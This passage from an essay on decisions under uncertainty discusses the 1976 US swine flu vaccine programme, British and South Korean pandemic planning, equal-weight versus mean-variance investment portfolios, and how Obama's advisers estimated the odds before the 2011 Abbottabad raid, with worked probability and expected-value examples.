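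Neustadt later made this into a general method with the historian Ernest May, in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before relying on a past case, decision-makers write down its likenesses to the present one and its differences from it. They also separate what they know from what is unclear and what they merely presume. For Fort Dix, the list might have looked like this:

| Likenesses to 1918 | Differences from 1918 |
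|---|---|
| A swine-type virus had passed between people. | It had spread in only one camp, where the Victoria strain soon dominated. |
| Young adults lacked protection. | Antibiotics could now treat the pneumonia that often followed flu. |
| In 1918, too, months passed between an early outbreak at an army camp and the main wave. | Swine flu had been mild when doctors last saw it in people, in the 1920s. |
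| One of 13 sick men had died. | One of perhaps 500 infected men had died. |

The last row divides the same death by two different counts. One death among the 13 people who fell sick is about 8 per cent, and one among 500 infected is 0.2 per cent. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, includes a table that gives the share of cases that ended in death as 2.5 to 10 per cent in 1918 and 0.1 to 0.2 per cent in 1968. Fort Dix therefore looked like 1918 if only the sick were counted, and like 1968 if everyone infected was. A single death can't show which year was closer, but the list would at least have shown Mathews that 1968 was a possible match.

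### Making the vaccine and giving it

Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished making the next season's supply. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, explain that farmers would normally slaughter the roosters at this point, and production could not then resume for several months. The government therefore had about two weeks to decide whether to make a swine flu vaccine, but until at least the summer to decide whether to inject anyone with it. Sencer's memo combined the two decisions into a single "go or no go" choice with the two-week deadline.

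Sencer had a medical reason not to wait for a second outbreak. The vaccine took two weeks to give protection, whereas flu developed within days of infection and could cross the country by plane, so his staff thought they would never catch up if they waited. He also risked being blamed, and one official warned him how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. At the White House, the deputy budget director saw no reason to make the president decide twice.

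One of the advisers, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington, wanted to make the vaccine and then wait. He thought doctors should be reluctant to put foreign material into 200 million bodies. At the March meeting he asked at what point in the course of the disease and their own preparations they would stop preparing to immunise everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. A *New York Times* reporter at the meeting remembered that nobody answered. Neustadt and Fineberg extend the question to any programme, asking what evidence, about which things, would make us change course, when, why, and to what.

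An answer could have become the trigger for a contingency plan in which the government made the vaccine and trained the staff, but began injections only if, say, a second outbreak exceeded a stated size. The planners of London's flood defences later built a strategy around triggers. In April Alexander wrote to Sencer to recommend holding back if no significant outbreak had appeared by September. By June Albert Sabin, who had developed one of the polio vaccines and stood beside Ford at the announcement, also favoured waiting, and proposed training volunteers who could vaccinate an entire area in a day or two.

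The CDC replied that most vaccination campaigns would take two or three months, while a pandemic strain could be widespread in less than two. Neustadt and Fineberg found weak points in this estimate. The CDC had assumed that emergency clinics would close on Sundays and hadn't considered training reserve staff in advance. One state's health commissioner told them that the state could have vaccinated everyone within reach in six weeks, but nobody tested this claim or the CDC's estimate.

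In July Ford asked whether anything had changed since March. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists privately thought the danger had been falling every week, but, as Neustadt and Fineberg put it, "there can be no fall-off from 'unknown'", and Ford went ahead.

### What a number would have changed

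A formal analysis appeared only on 30 September, the day before vaccinations began. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. Some of the government's advisers took part. The analysis used a 10 per cent chance of an epidemic, which could cost more than $6 billion without preventive measures. Buying the vaccine would cost 50 cents per person in the target group, and administering it would cost another 50 cents.

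On these figures, offering the vaccine to everyone did not give the greatest net benefit. Schoenbaum and colleagues advised that a programme for adults aged 25 and over would be worth its cost if more than 59 per cent of them accepted. Acceptance mattered because much of the money would be spent whether or not people came. A Gallup poll at the end of August found that 53 per cent of Americans intended to be vaccinated, so even the smaller programme looked doubtful.

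The same costs can be used for a rough comparison of vaccinating at once with waiting for a trigger. Suppose that the vaccine has already been made for all 213 million Americans, and that giving it would cost another $107 million. Suppose also that vaccinating before an epidemic would prevent a third of the $6 billion loss, or $2 billion. If *p* is the chance of an epidemic and *f* is the share of that benefit that would survive a late start, then vaccinating now is worth 2,000*p* − 107, in millions of dollars, and waiting is worth *p*(2,000*f* − 107). Waiting is better when

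*f* > 1 − 107(1 − *p*) / 2,000*p*.

| Chance of an epidemic | Share of the benefit a late start must keep for waiting to be better |
|---|---|
| 20% | 79% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 5% | None |
| 2% | None |

At a probability of 20 per cent, the CDC's argument about speed is decisive, because waiting would make sense only if a late start were almost as good as an early one. Waiting is better at 5 per cent or less, even if a late start would help nobody. The advisers' private estimates in March covered this whole range, so asking for their numbers would have revealed a disagreement that the word "possible" hid.

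Advisers' estimates of the chance of a pandemic should also have fallen by July. Suppose a virus that was going to cause a pandemic had a 1 in 5 chance of going undetected from February to July, while a virus that had died out was certain to go undetected. By Bayes' rule, an adviser who began at 20 per cent would then be at 0.04/(0.04 + 0.80), or just under 5 per cent, and one who began at 10 per cent would be at about 2 per cent. For both of them, the argument over how fast flu travels would no longer have affected the decision.

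That conclusion depends on the 1 in 5. Sencer and Millar point out that in 1918 widespread outbreaks came only in late summer, after a first outbreak at Fort Riley in April. Someone who took this to mean that a dangerous virus had an even chance of staying hidden would lower their estimate only from 20 to 11 per cent, and speed would still matter. Experts could have argued about that figure in July, and they would have had more evidence by September, the date Alexander proposed.

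### The outcome and its defence

Vaccinations began on 1 October, later than planned. Trials had shown that one dose did not work well in children, and manufacturers had refused to bottle the vaccine until Congress made the federal government the defendant in any lawsuits. By mid-December more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Investigators traced all but one of that autumn's swine flu cases directly to pigs.

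In November a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis. More reports followed, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December. The syndrome seemed to be about eleven times as common among vaccinated people, but their risk of getting it was only about 1 in 105,000, and their risk of dying from it was 1 in 2 million. For 40 million people, those rates imply about 380 cases and 20 deaths. According to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, later research on flu vaccines ranges from finding no proven link to finding one extra case per million people vaccinated.

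The doctor who ran the CDC's monitoring had expected some neurological side effects. But nobody had worked out what to do if a rare one appeared while there was no pandemic, even though most advisers had thought from the start that a pandemic was unlikely.

Sencer lost his job in February 1977. Thirty years later, he and Donald Millar, who had managed the vaccinations at the CDC, defended the programme. They accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate", but argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. The programme cost $137 million, and a pandemic could have cost far more. They also say that the CDC had played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of the health secretary's staff brought it up. That is hard to reconcile with Sencer's own memo, in which he listed facts linking the new virus to the 1918 pandemic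 and its 450,000 American deaths.

Their main argument is stronger than the programme's reputation suggests. The 1918 pandemic killed more than 400 of every 100,000 Americans. If a virus like that returned, a vaccine that protected half the people who took it would prevent about 4,000 deaths for every 2 million people vaccinated, and the side effect would cause one. Considering only deaths, vaccination was better than doing nothing if the chance of another 1918 was above 1 in 4,000. Even the very long odds of 1 in 2,500 are above that threshold. But Alexander wanted to have the vaccine ready and then wait, rather than do nothing, and Sencer and Millar's only reply is that the virus might have spread too fast.

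The absence of a pandemic, like the safe return of Artemis II, is weak evidence of who was right. It favours an adviser who had put the chance at 2 per cent over one who had put it at 20 per cent by a ratio of only about 1.2. It also does not show that the World Health Organization judged the evidence better when it recommended a policy of "wait and see". Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best*, found that the organization made that decision because of the limits on what its member states could do.

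We can learn more from hindsight about the steps that people skipped. Officials could have asked in March for a trial of two doses in children, as some outside scientists did, whether or not the virus later returned. Neustadt and Fineberg go further and argue that waiting with a trigger would have served the country well even if there had been another outbreak. They may be right, but their claim is untested because no other outbreak occurred.

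### Britain's plan for influenza

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the UK was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Hallett, a retired judge who chairs the Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza. The strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and keeping the country running.

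Hallett found that the government virtually abandoned the strategy when it first faced Covid-19. The strategy dealt inadequately with preventing infections and with the economic and social harm that trying to prevent them could cause. Britain also had no system that it could quickly expand for testing, contact tracing and isolation. On 23 March 2020 the government ordered most people to stay at home, a measure Hallett describes as previously unimaginable.

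Unlike the Americans in 1976, British planners had several recent outbreaks to learn from. The figures below come from Hallett's table and are approximate.

| Outbreak | Known cases or share of people infected | Share of cases that died | Widespread infection without symptoms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu, 1918 | Over 90% | 2.5–10% | Yes |
| Flu, 2009 | Over 90% eventually | 0.01–0.02% | Yes |
| SARS, 2002–03 | 8,096 cases | 9.6% | No |
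| MERS, from 2012 | 2,519 cases | 34.3% | Not at first |
| Covid-19, from 2019 | Over 90% | 0.67–1.18% of infections | Yes |

SARS and MERS were coronaviruses that killed a large share of the people they infected but never spread widely. They seem to have shaped British expectations of any new disease other than flu. In its 2017 National Risk Register, the government allowed for between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths in a flu pandemic, but only up to 100 from a new infectious disease. Covid-19 belonged to the same family as SARS and spread like flu. Listing its similarities to each would have shown planners that neither was a safe guide on its own. They couldn't have made that list before the virus appeared, but in 2011 they could have asked what would happen if a coronavirus spread through people without symptoms.

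Even a crude calculation would have shown that the question deserved some weight. Hallett's table has six pandemics of respiratory disease between 1889 and 2010. Five were flu, and the one that began in 1889 may have been flu or a coronavirus. If it was flu, the rule of succession puts the chance that the next such pandemic would be something else at 1 in 8. If it was a coronavirus, the chance is 1 in 4. These figures are rough because they rest on six data points, and counting SARS and MERS should raise them. They still support putting flu first, as Hallett does, since it remains the largest predictable threat of this kind. Hallett criticises Britain for planning for flu to the effective exclusion of everything else.

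In Savage's decision table, where each column is a possible state of the world, the 2011 strategy had many acts but only one column, a flu pandemic. It allowed for uncertainty about how bad the flu would be, but assumed the disease would be flu.

Some of this judgement relies on hindsight. An expert witness told the Inquiry in 2023 that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. He and a colleague said that nobody could reasonably expect the UK to have been fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale, and Hallett agrees. Criticism of the missing testing system is fairer, because SARS and MERS had already shown that a country might need one.

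The Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, examined the decisions made after the virus arrived and called the response "too little, too late". It cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. The modellers reached that number by comparing what happened with a simulated England, so it depends on their assumptions about how people would have behaved in that extra week. It is better evidence that the delay increased deaths than it is of the exact number.

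### A plan built on MERS

South Korea planned with MERS in mind. In May 2015 a traveller brought the disease home from the Middle East, and it spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The government then changed its rules so that laboratories could get new tests approved quickly in an emergency and officials could trace contacts more easily. In February 2020, within weeks of its first Covid-19 case, the country was testing on a large scale. By the end of that year it had recorded fewer than 1,000 deaths from Covid-19, while Britain, with about 1.3 times as many people, had recorded more than 70,000.

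The difference may not be due to MERS alone. South Koreans were more used to wearing masks, their land border is closed, and the virus may have entered Britain from many more places at once. Nobody can separate the effects of these causes by comparing only two countries in one pandemic.

South Korea's preparations also came from the memory of a single outbreak, MERS, which was a poor match for Covid-19 in some ways. MERS was far deadlier and much less likely to spread from people who felt well. The preparations worked anyway, partly because a test can detect infection in people without symptoms, even if the people who set up the laboratories had patients with symptoms in mind. Against a new flu, which usually passes from person to person faster, contact tracing might have fallen behind.

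Hallett recommends that British governments assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on a single "reasonable worst-case scenario". The report suggests planning around the features that make a virus dangerous, such as how easily it spreads, how often it kills and whether people pass it on before they feel ill. Hallett also warns that false alarms are expensive and can make people ignore the next warning, as critics of the 1976 programme had feared. Preparations that suit several kinds of outbreak make it easier to balance the risk of a false alarm against the risk of being unprepared. A stock of flu drugs is useful only if the next pandemic is flu, while laboratories that can quickly produce a test for a new virus would be useful in either case. They can also work on ordinary infections between pandemics.

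## Investing with a short price record

Researchers can test investment methods many times on past prices, which they can't do with a single decision like the one on swine flu. They take the prices up to some past month, use them to choose a portfolio, see how it did the following month, and repeat this for every later month. The results show how many data points a calculated optimum needs before it beats a simple rule, usually 1/N, which puts an equal share of the money into each of N assets.

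### The calculated optimum

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets for an investor who cares only about the average return and its variance, a measure of how widely returns swing. The method, mean-variance optimisation, chooses the holdings *x* that maximise

*x*′*μ* − (*γ*/2) *x*′*Σx*.

Here *μ* lists each asset's expected return above a safe rate, *Σ* is a table of the assets' variances and covariances (how each pair moves together), and *γ* is how much the investor dislikes risk. The solution is *x* = (1/*γ*) *Σ*⁻¹*μ*. If *μ* and *Σ* are right, no other portfolio does better by this standard, but investors have to estimate both. That requires 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50.

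Expected returns are the hardest inputs to estimate. If an asset's return has a standard deviation (its volatility) of 20 per cent a year, ten years of data give its average return with a typical error of 20/√10, or 6.3 percentage points. Reducing that error to 1 point would take 400 years of data. Daily prices help to measure volatility but hardly improve the estimate of average return, because average growth over a decade depends only on the first and last prices. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) describes a central finding of earlier research that errors in expected returns do far more damage than errors in covariances. It also cites Michaud's 1989 description of mean-variance optimisation as an "error-maximiser".

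An example from DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, shows why. Two assets each have an expected return of 8 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.99. They are practically the same asset, so the best portfolio holds half of each. Now suppose that an investor estimates the first return at 9 per cent. The formula makes the two holdings proportional to

9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91.

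These add up to 0.17, so the investor puts 635 per cent of their money into the first asset and −535 per cent into the second. A negative holding means borrowing the asset and selling it, here to buy more of the first. Because the two assets move together so closely, the formula treats the imaginary one-point difference as a nearly safe profit.

The investor still earns 8 per cent on average, but the portfolio's volatility rises from 20 to 26 per cent. Errors of this size are common. With ten years of data, the estimated gap between two such assets would be wrong by at least one percentage point about a quarter of the time. If the correlation were 0.5, the same error would move the holdings only to 59 and 41 per cent.

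### Fourteen methods against equal shares

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 methods of choosing a portfolio with dividing the money equally among the assets, using seven datasets. Several of the methods had been designed to cope with estimation error. None was consistently better than equal division on the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the safe rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns), the certainty-equivalent return (the safe return that an investor would accept in place of the portfolio) or the amount of trading required.

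In the 2006 draft's results for sectors of the US stock market, the best portfolio in hindsight had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, an equal split among the sectors had 0.19, and mean-variance optimisation using only the previous ten years of data had 0.08. In an international dataset, the optimised holding of a world share index sometimes exceeded a thousand times the investor's wealth.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the basic method would need. In the simplest case the investor knows the covariances and estimates only the returns, from *M* months of data. Estimation error then costs the investor *N*/(2*γM*) on average. Using equal shares costs (*S*² − *E*²)/(2*γ*), where *S* is the Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and *E* is that of equal shares. Optimisation is better once

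*M* > *N* / (*S*² − *E*²).

For the US stock market, the calculation uses 0.15 for *S* and 0.12 for *E*, which gives 3,086 months of data for 25 assets and 6,173 for 50. The published estimates, which also allow for errors in the covariances, are more than 3,000 months (250 years) and more than 6,000 months (500 years). Investors typically use five or ten years of data. The draft repeats the calculation for other Sharpe ratios.

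| Best possible portfolio | Equal shares | Months needed, 25 assets | Months needed, 50 assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | Over 200 | About 600 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | About 1,000 | About 2,000 |
| 0.15 | 0.08 | Over 1,600 | Over 3,200 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | Over 3,000 | Over 6,000 |

Optimisation took longest to beat equal shares when equal shares were already close to the best portfolio. In one simulation, the best portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.1477 and equal shares had 0.1447. Optimisation needed 29,227 months of data to do better, but an investor who kept equal shares would have lost almost nothing. So a figure like 500 years partly reflects how little there was to gain, as well as how little an investor can learn from ten years of prices.

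### Bias and variance

An estimate's expected squared error is the square of its bias plus its variance. Bias is the average error the estimate would have over many samples, and variance measures how much the estimate would change from one sample to the next. Dividing money equally among the assets has no variance, because the rule ignores the data, but it is biased whenever the best portfolio is unequal.

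Suppose the true average returns of a group of funds vary around a known group average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each fund has a volatility of 20 per cent. An investor could estimate a fund's return from its own record, use the group average for every fund, or blend the two. The table gives each method's average squared error, in squared percentage points.

| Years of data | Fund's own record | Group average | Best blend | Weight on own record in the blend |
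|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 4 | 3.6 | 9% |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.36 | 91% |

With ten years of data, ignoring each fund's record is ten times as accurate as trusting it, but with a thousand years of data the reverse is true.

In *Risk Savvy*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer writes that Markowitz's method is optimal in an ideal world of known risks, but not necessarily in an uncertain one like the stock market (quoted in Collins, *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*). He adds that Markowitz himself split his retirement money 50-50. Markowitz explained that he would have felt stupid if shares had soared without him or crashed with him, which is close to minimising the largest regret.

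Gigerenzer claims that simple rules win both when data are few, as in the first row of the table, and when the world is unstable. The last row assumes that a fund's average return stays the same for a thousand years. If it drifts, older data reduce the variance but add bias, so waiting for a longer record may never help. Collins finds the argument from instability more convincing and has stopped citing the 500 years. However, instability favours equal shares only if they stay reasonably close to the best portfolio as conditions change.

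### Better inputs

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argues that the comparison was unfair because it gave optimisation poor forecasts. Collins repeats the paper's example from February 2009, when the S&P 500 index of large US companies had a five-year return of −5.66 per cent and a major bond index had returned about 3 per cent. The mechanical procedure uses those returns as forecasts, but nobody who expected them to continue would have held shares.

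Kritzman and colleagues, who call dividing money equally among N assets (1/N) "a capitulation to cynicism", built more than 50,000 portfolios from 13 datasets. In one approach, they ignored expected returns and minimised variance. In the others, they estimated expected returns from either a fixed long-run average from before the test began or all the data available up to each date. The optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares.

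DeMiguel and colleagues had also tested a minimum-variance portfolio that never sold borrowed assets. In their draft, it had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal shares in four of the six datasets reported, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. Letting the record grow over time helped only slightly. The fixed long-run average is the more important difference, because it replaces a few recent years with something closer to a proxy. But researchers must judge which history to use, and because they know how markets turned out, they can easily choose one that favours their method. Choosing only a few datasets can mislead in the same way, so Bowei Li, in a working paper, compares 1/N across many datasets with 13 rules that other researchers had reported as beating it. Collins mentions a 2018 paper by Hsu and colleagues, which suggests that most of the reported advantage of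 optimisation disappears after accounting for selective testing and publication.

Another remedy is the blend in the table, which statisticians call shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards a common value. It follows from Bayes' rule if the prior is a bell curve centred on the group average. DeMiguel and colleagues tested a version called Bayes-Stein, which did only slightly better than plain optimisation. It pulled the estimated returns between 31 and 66 per cent of the way to the common value, but the researchers concluded that it still relied too much on the estimates.

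In the fund example, with ten years of data, estimates should be pulled 91 per cent of the way toward the average across funds. An investor who believed that true returns varied by 10 points between funds, instead of 2, would pull them only 29 per cent of the way. Their average squared error would be about 21, half that of trusting the records but five times that of ignoring them. Shrinkage narrows the gap with the simple rule, but with so few data the prior has to be strong to close it.

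### Simple rules as strong priors

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved a general connection of this kind. They studied two heuristics, tallying and take-the-best. In predicting a football match, tallying gives equal weight to clues such as league position and playing at home, whereas linear regression estimates a weight for each clue from past matches. Take-the-best uses only the most reliable clue that separates two options.

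Their first model assumes that people know which way each clue points but not how much it matters. Its prior for each weight is half of a bell curve, starting at zero, with width *η*. If *η* is large, the data determine the weights, much as in regression. As *η* shrinks, the prior overwhelms the data, and every weight approaches the prior's average, about 0.8*η*. Since the weights are then equal and only the sign of the total matters, the prediction is the same as tallying. A second model, whose prior suppresses the overlap between clues, approaches take-the-best as that prior strengthens.

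Parpart and colleagues tested these models on 20 datasets that other researchers had used to show that simple rules can beat regression. Priors of intermediate strength predicted best in all 20. For house prices, take-the-best beat regression when both learned from 20 cases but lost when they learned from 100. On this account, ordinary regression fails with few data because it has effectively no prior, much as a uniform prior gave odd answers after one or two spaceflights, so the success of simple rules is evidence against weak priors rather than against Bayes' rule.

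That settles the question in principle more than in practice, because Parpart and colleagues found the best strength by checking how each prior performed on test cases. A person with 20 cases and no test cases has to guess the strength, and the fund example shows that a bad guess can be worse than ignoring the data. A simple rule is reasonable for someone who has good grounds for a strong prior but little idea exactly how strong it should be.

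*The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a 2012 proof that if an investor prepares for the worst among a widening set of possible return distributions, their best portfolio approaches equal shares. DeMiguel and colleagues describe a similar method that allows for errors in the expected returns but not in the covariances, and its limit is the minimum-variance portfolio. Extreme caution therefore leads to equal shares only if the investor doubts nearly everything about the return distribution, including the covariances.

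### Equal shares in recent tests

Newer data have weakened the case for equal shares without overturning it. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the 2009 study with prices up to 2023 and deducted trading costs. Again no method beat equal shares on every dataset, but more methods did so on some. For US industries, plain optimisation had a Sharpe ratio of 0.06, against 0.22 for equal shares. For a set of portfolios sorted mainly by company size and value, it had 0.42 against 0.19. In the 2006 draft, optimisation had scored about zero on an earlier version of that dataset. Equal shares still did better on both datasets by certainty-equivalent return.

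Better forecasts seem to help more than better formulas. *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* (2025) used machine learning to predict the returns of the 500 largest firms and tested the portfolios on data from 1983 to 2021. The optimised portfolio had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.15, compared with 0.69 for an equally weighted portfolio, but its worst loss was 68 per cent. A version that allowed for uncertainty in the forecasts had a ratio of 1.19 and a worst loss of 49 per cent, slightly less than the equally weighted portfolio's 54 per cent.

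Yadav, Sharma and Mehra (2026), in *Shrinkage Estimators for Mean and Covariance*, found that shrinking the covariances usually improved optimised portfolios in six stock markets, though no version was best in all of them. They compared these portfolios with other optimised ones, not with equal shares. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, combined 13 forecasts of US share returns rather than dividing money among assets. Equal weights minimise the variance of the combined error if every row of the covariance table has the same total. This was nearly true for forecasts one month ahead, where shrinking the optimised weights heavily towards equal weights worked best. For forecasts a year or two ahead, optimised weights did best.

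Trading costs can also remove a strategy's advantage. In *Revisiting Equity-Bond Diversification under Tail Risk and Structural Market Change* (2026), six optimised strategies had a smaller worst loss than equal shares before costs, but not all of them did after costs.

Recent news about "equal-weight" funds compares them with funds that hold more of the largest companies. Ceco, Shi and Wong (2026), in *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets*, explain that equal weights fall behind when a few large companies come to dominate the market. Neither kind of fund estimates expected returns, so the result doesn't show whether estimating them is worthwhile.

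Yuan and Zhou, in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, offer an explanation for the mixed record. If one common influence drives all returns and the remaining variation is independent noise, an equally weighted portfolio approaches the best one as the number of assets grows, because the noise cancels out. Optimisation helps more when there are few assets or when an investor has found a genuinely profitable pattern in returns.

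### From portfolios to single decisions

Some of this applies to one-off decisions. Choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to select one whose value has been overestimated. Suppose a city compares ten equally good bridge designs, and its estimates of their benefits have independent errors of typically £10 million. On average, the design that looks best will look about £15 million better than it is. Shrinking the estimates towards what similar bridges achieved corrects for this. The planner who blended a review of a new tram with the record of past railways was doing the same thing.

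The extreme damage from small errors mostly does not carry over to choices between a few distinct options. It arises because an investor can borrow one asset to buy more of another, and a town deciding whether to build a reservoir can't scale up its choice in this way. If the investor in the two-asset example had been forced to choose one asset outright, the mistaken estimate would have lost them almost nothing, since the two were equally good. The failures of mean-variance optimisation are therefore weak evidence against calculating expected utilities for a few distinct options. An error large enough to change the choice between very different options can still do serious harm, and a town can't revise its choice the following month as an investor can.

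The thresholds in months don't apply to decisions about emigrating or vaccinating a country either. They come from comparing average results over endless repetitions, and they depend on Sharpe ratios, which have no counterpart in such decisions. Equal shares also have no direct counterpart when someone must choose a single option, as a nurse must when deciding whether to move to Canada. Much of their success comes from spreading money across assets whose errors partly cancel.

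People can still give equal weight to each of N possible futures, but they must then decide what counts as a separate future. Collins raises the same problem about investing. An investor who divides money equally among two bond funds and three share funds puts 60 per cent into shares, but one who first divides it equally between bonds and shares puts in 50 per cent. Similarly, a council that gives equal weight to a wet future and a dry one puts the chance of a dry future at one half. If it splits the dry future into short and long droughts and weights all three futures equally, that chance rises to two thirds, although nobody has learned anything new about the river.

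## The 2011 raid on Abbottabad

In spring 2011 President Barack Obama had to decide whether to attack a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Bin Laden led al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Estimates by Obama's advisers of the chance that bin Laden was there ranged from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent. Scholars still disagree about whether these numbers helped.

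### The evidence and the options

The CIA found the compound in 2010 by following a man who had once been bin Laden's courier. Michael Morell, then the agency's deputy director, describes the evidence in CBS News' *Retired Admiral Bill McRaven and Michael Morell on the Raid*. The house stood behind walls 12 to 18 feet high and had no telephone or internet connection, and the residents burned their rubbish instead of putting it out for collection. One family never left, and its size and the ages of its children matched what the CIA expected of bin Laden's family. But nobody had seen him, and a drug dealer might have lived similarly. Earlier leads had failed, including one that involved flying a helicopter 14,200 feet up the Hindu Kush.

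Planners had far more data about raids. Admiral William McRaven, who planned this one, says in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that he had commanded, joined or reviewed about 10,000 special operations missions. American forces were raiding ten or twelve compounds a night in Afghanistan. They had much less experience flying 162 miles into Pakistan without its government's knowledge, to a house about a mile from a major police station.

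Obama could wait, bomb the compound, fire a small missile from a drone or send in a team. According to the 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The President Considers*, bombing would have endangered the neighbours, and a drone strike might have killed whoever was inside without showing who it was. A raid could show who was there and recover documents, but it could also get Americans killed or start a fight with Pakistani troops.

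The leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95 per cent, most of the others said about 80, and Morell said 60. The lowest figures came from a "red team", a group told to look for weaknesses in the case. McRaven remembers its range as 40 to 60 per cent, while other accounts put the lowest estimate at 30. The journalist Mark Bowden, who interviewed Obama for a book about the raid, put it at 20 in WFSU's *Myths And Facts About The Osama Bin Laden Raid* (2012).

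The advisers had all seen the same evidence, and Morell thought they disagreed because of their past experience. He had worked on the mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and he thought the circumstantial case against Iraq had been stronger than this one. The counterterrorism officers had recently had a run of successes, so in effect they and Morell were judging the evidence by different proxies.

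### Two readings of "50-50"

After hearing the estimates, Obama told his advisers, "This is 50-50." He later complained that they had given him "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013) argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that Obama could have reduced the estimates to a single number. Suppose 40 per cent of the marbles in one urn are red and 80 per cent in another, and someone draws a marble without knowing which urn it comes from. The chance of red is 60 per cent. Acting as if it were lower gives the first urn extra weight without any reason to think it more likely. Someone who finds the higher figure twice as credible would put the chance at 67 per cent. Weighting estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent equally gives 69 per cent.

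Obama's estimate of 50 percent was well below that. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that he may have leaned towards caution, or fallen back on even odds as people often do when a question is complicated. They think caution belongs in the value a person puts on a bad outcome, not in its probability. Someone who adjusted probabilities out of caution would lower their estimate of the chance of finding bin Laden but raise their estimate of the chance of a terrorist attack, so the numbers would no longer mean the same thing.

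Averaging works only if the advisers share their evidence. In one of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts start by giving a war a 5 per cent chance. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30 per cent, while the other learns of air force exercises and raises it to 40. If the two clues are independent, the combined probability under Bayes' rule is 84 per cent, far above either estimate. Obama's advisers had the same evidence, so an average made sense, but the result still depended on whom he trusted. The average rises to 78 per cent without the red team, whose job was to be sceptical, and falls to 60 without the team leader, who had a stake in the case.

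The economist John Kay rejects this account in *The Point Of Probabilities*, which draws on a book he wrote with Mervyn King. Kay and King think Obama meant that he didn't know whether bin Laden was there and would have to decide anyway, not that the probability was 0.5. On their reading, the percentages added nothing, and the task was to make a good choice despite the uncertainty.

Obama's other remarks give them some support. A week after the raid he called it "a 55-45 situation" and explained that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) includes the clip. He doesn't seem to have cared much whether the figure was 50 or 55. But he had also said that he couldn't base the decision on "any greater certainty than that", and he told Bowden that if he went ahead, it would be on that basis. This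 sounds like a test of whether the raid would be worth it even at 50-50 odds. If so, he was using 50 per cent as a number, though not necessarily as his best estimate.

### How likely did it have to be?

A break-even probability is the probability at which two options are equally good. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and catching or killing bin Laden, with proof of his identity, scores 100. The other scores below are invented, but they reflect the advantages and drawbacks the advisers discussed.

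| Option | Bin Laden there | Bin Laden not there |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Bomb | 45 | −60 |
| Drone strike | 40 | −10 |
| Raid | 95 | −30 |

If *p* is the chance that he is there, the raid has an expected value of 125*p* − 30 and the drone strike 50*p* − 10. Doing nothing is best below 20 per cent, the drone strike between 20 and 27 per cent, and the raid above that. Bombing is never best. With these scores, the raid is the best option at Obama's estimate of 50, the average of 69 and even the red team's 30, but not at Bowden's 20.

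Suppose that raiding an empty compound would be much worse, at −100, because it would probably lead to a battle with the Pakistani army. The break-even point between the raid and the drone strike then rises to 62 per cent. The drone strike would be the better choice if Obama used his own figure of 50 per cent, but the raid would be better if he used the average of 69.

Kay and King are therefore right that Obama may not have needed a precise probability, but he could know that only by asking how low it would have to be to change his mind. He could have avoided probabilities altogether by using minimax regret, which favors the raid. Its largest regret in the table is 30, compared with 55 for the drone strike and 95 for doing nothing. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, made an argument of this kind. In an extract from Bowden's account on Longreads, he urges Obama to ask what the average American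 would say if the government had passed up its best chance in years to get bin Laden. But maximin, which also uses no probabilities, favors doing nothing, so Obama would still have had to choose between the rules.

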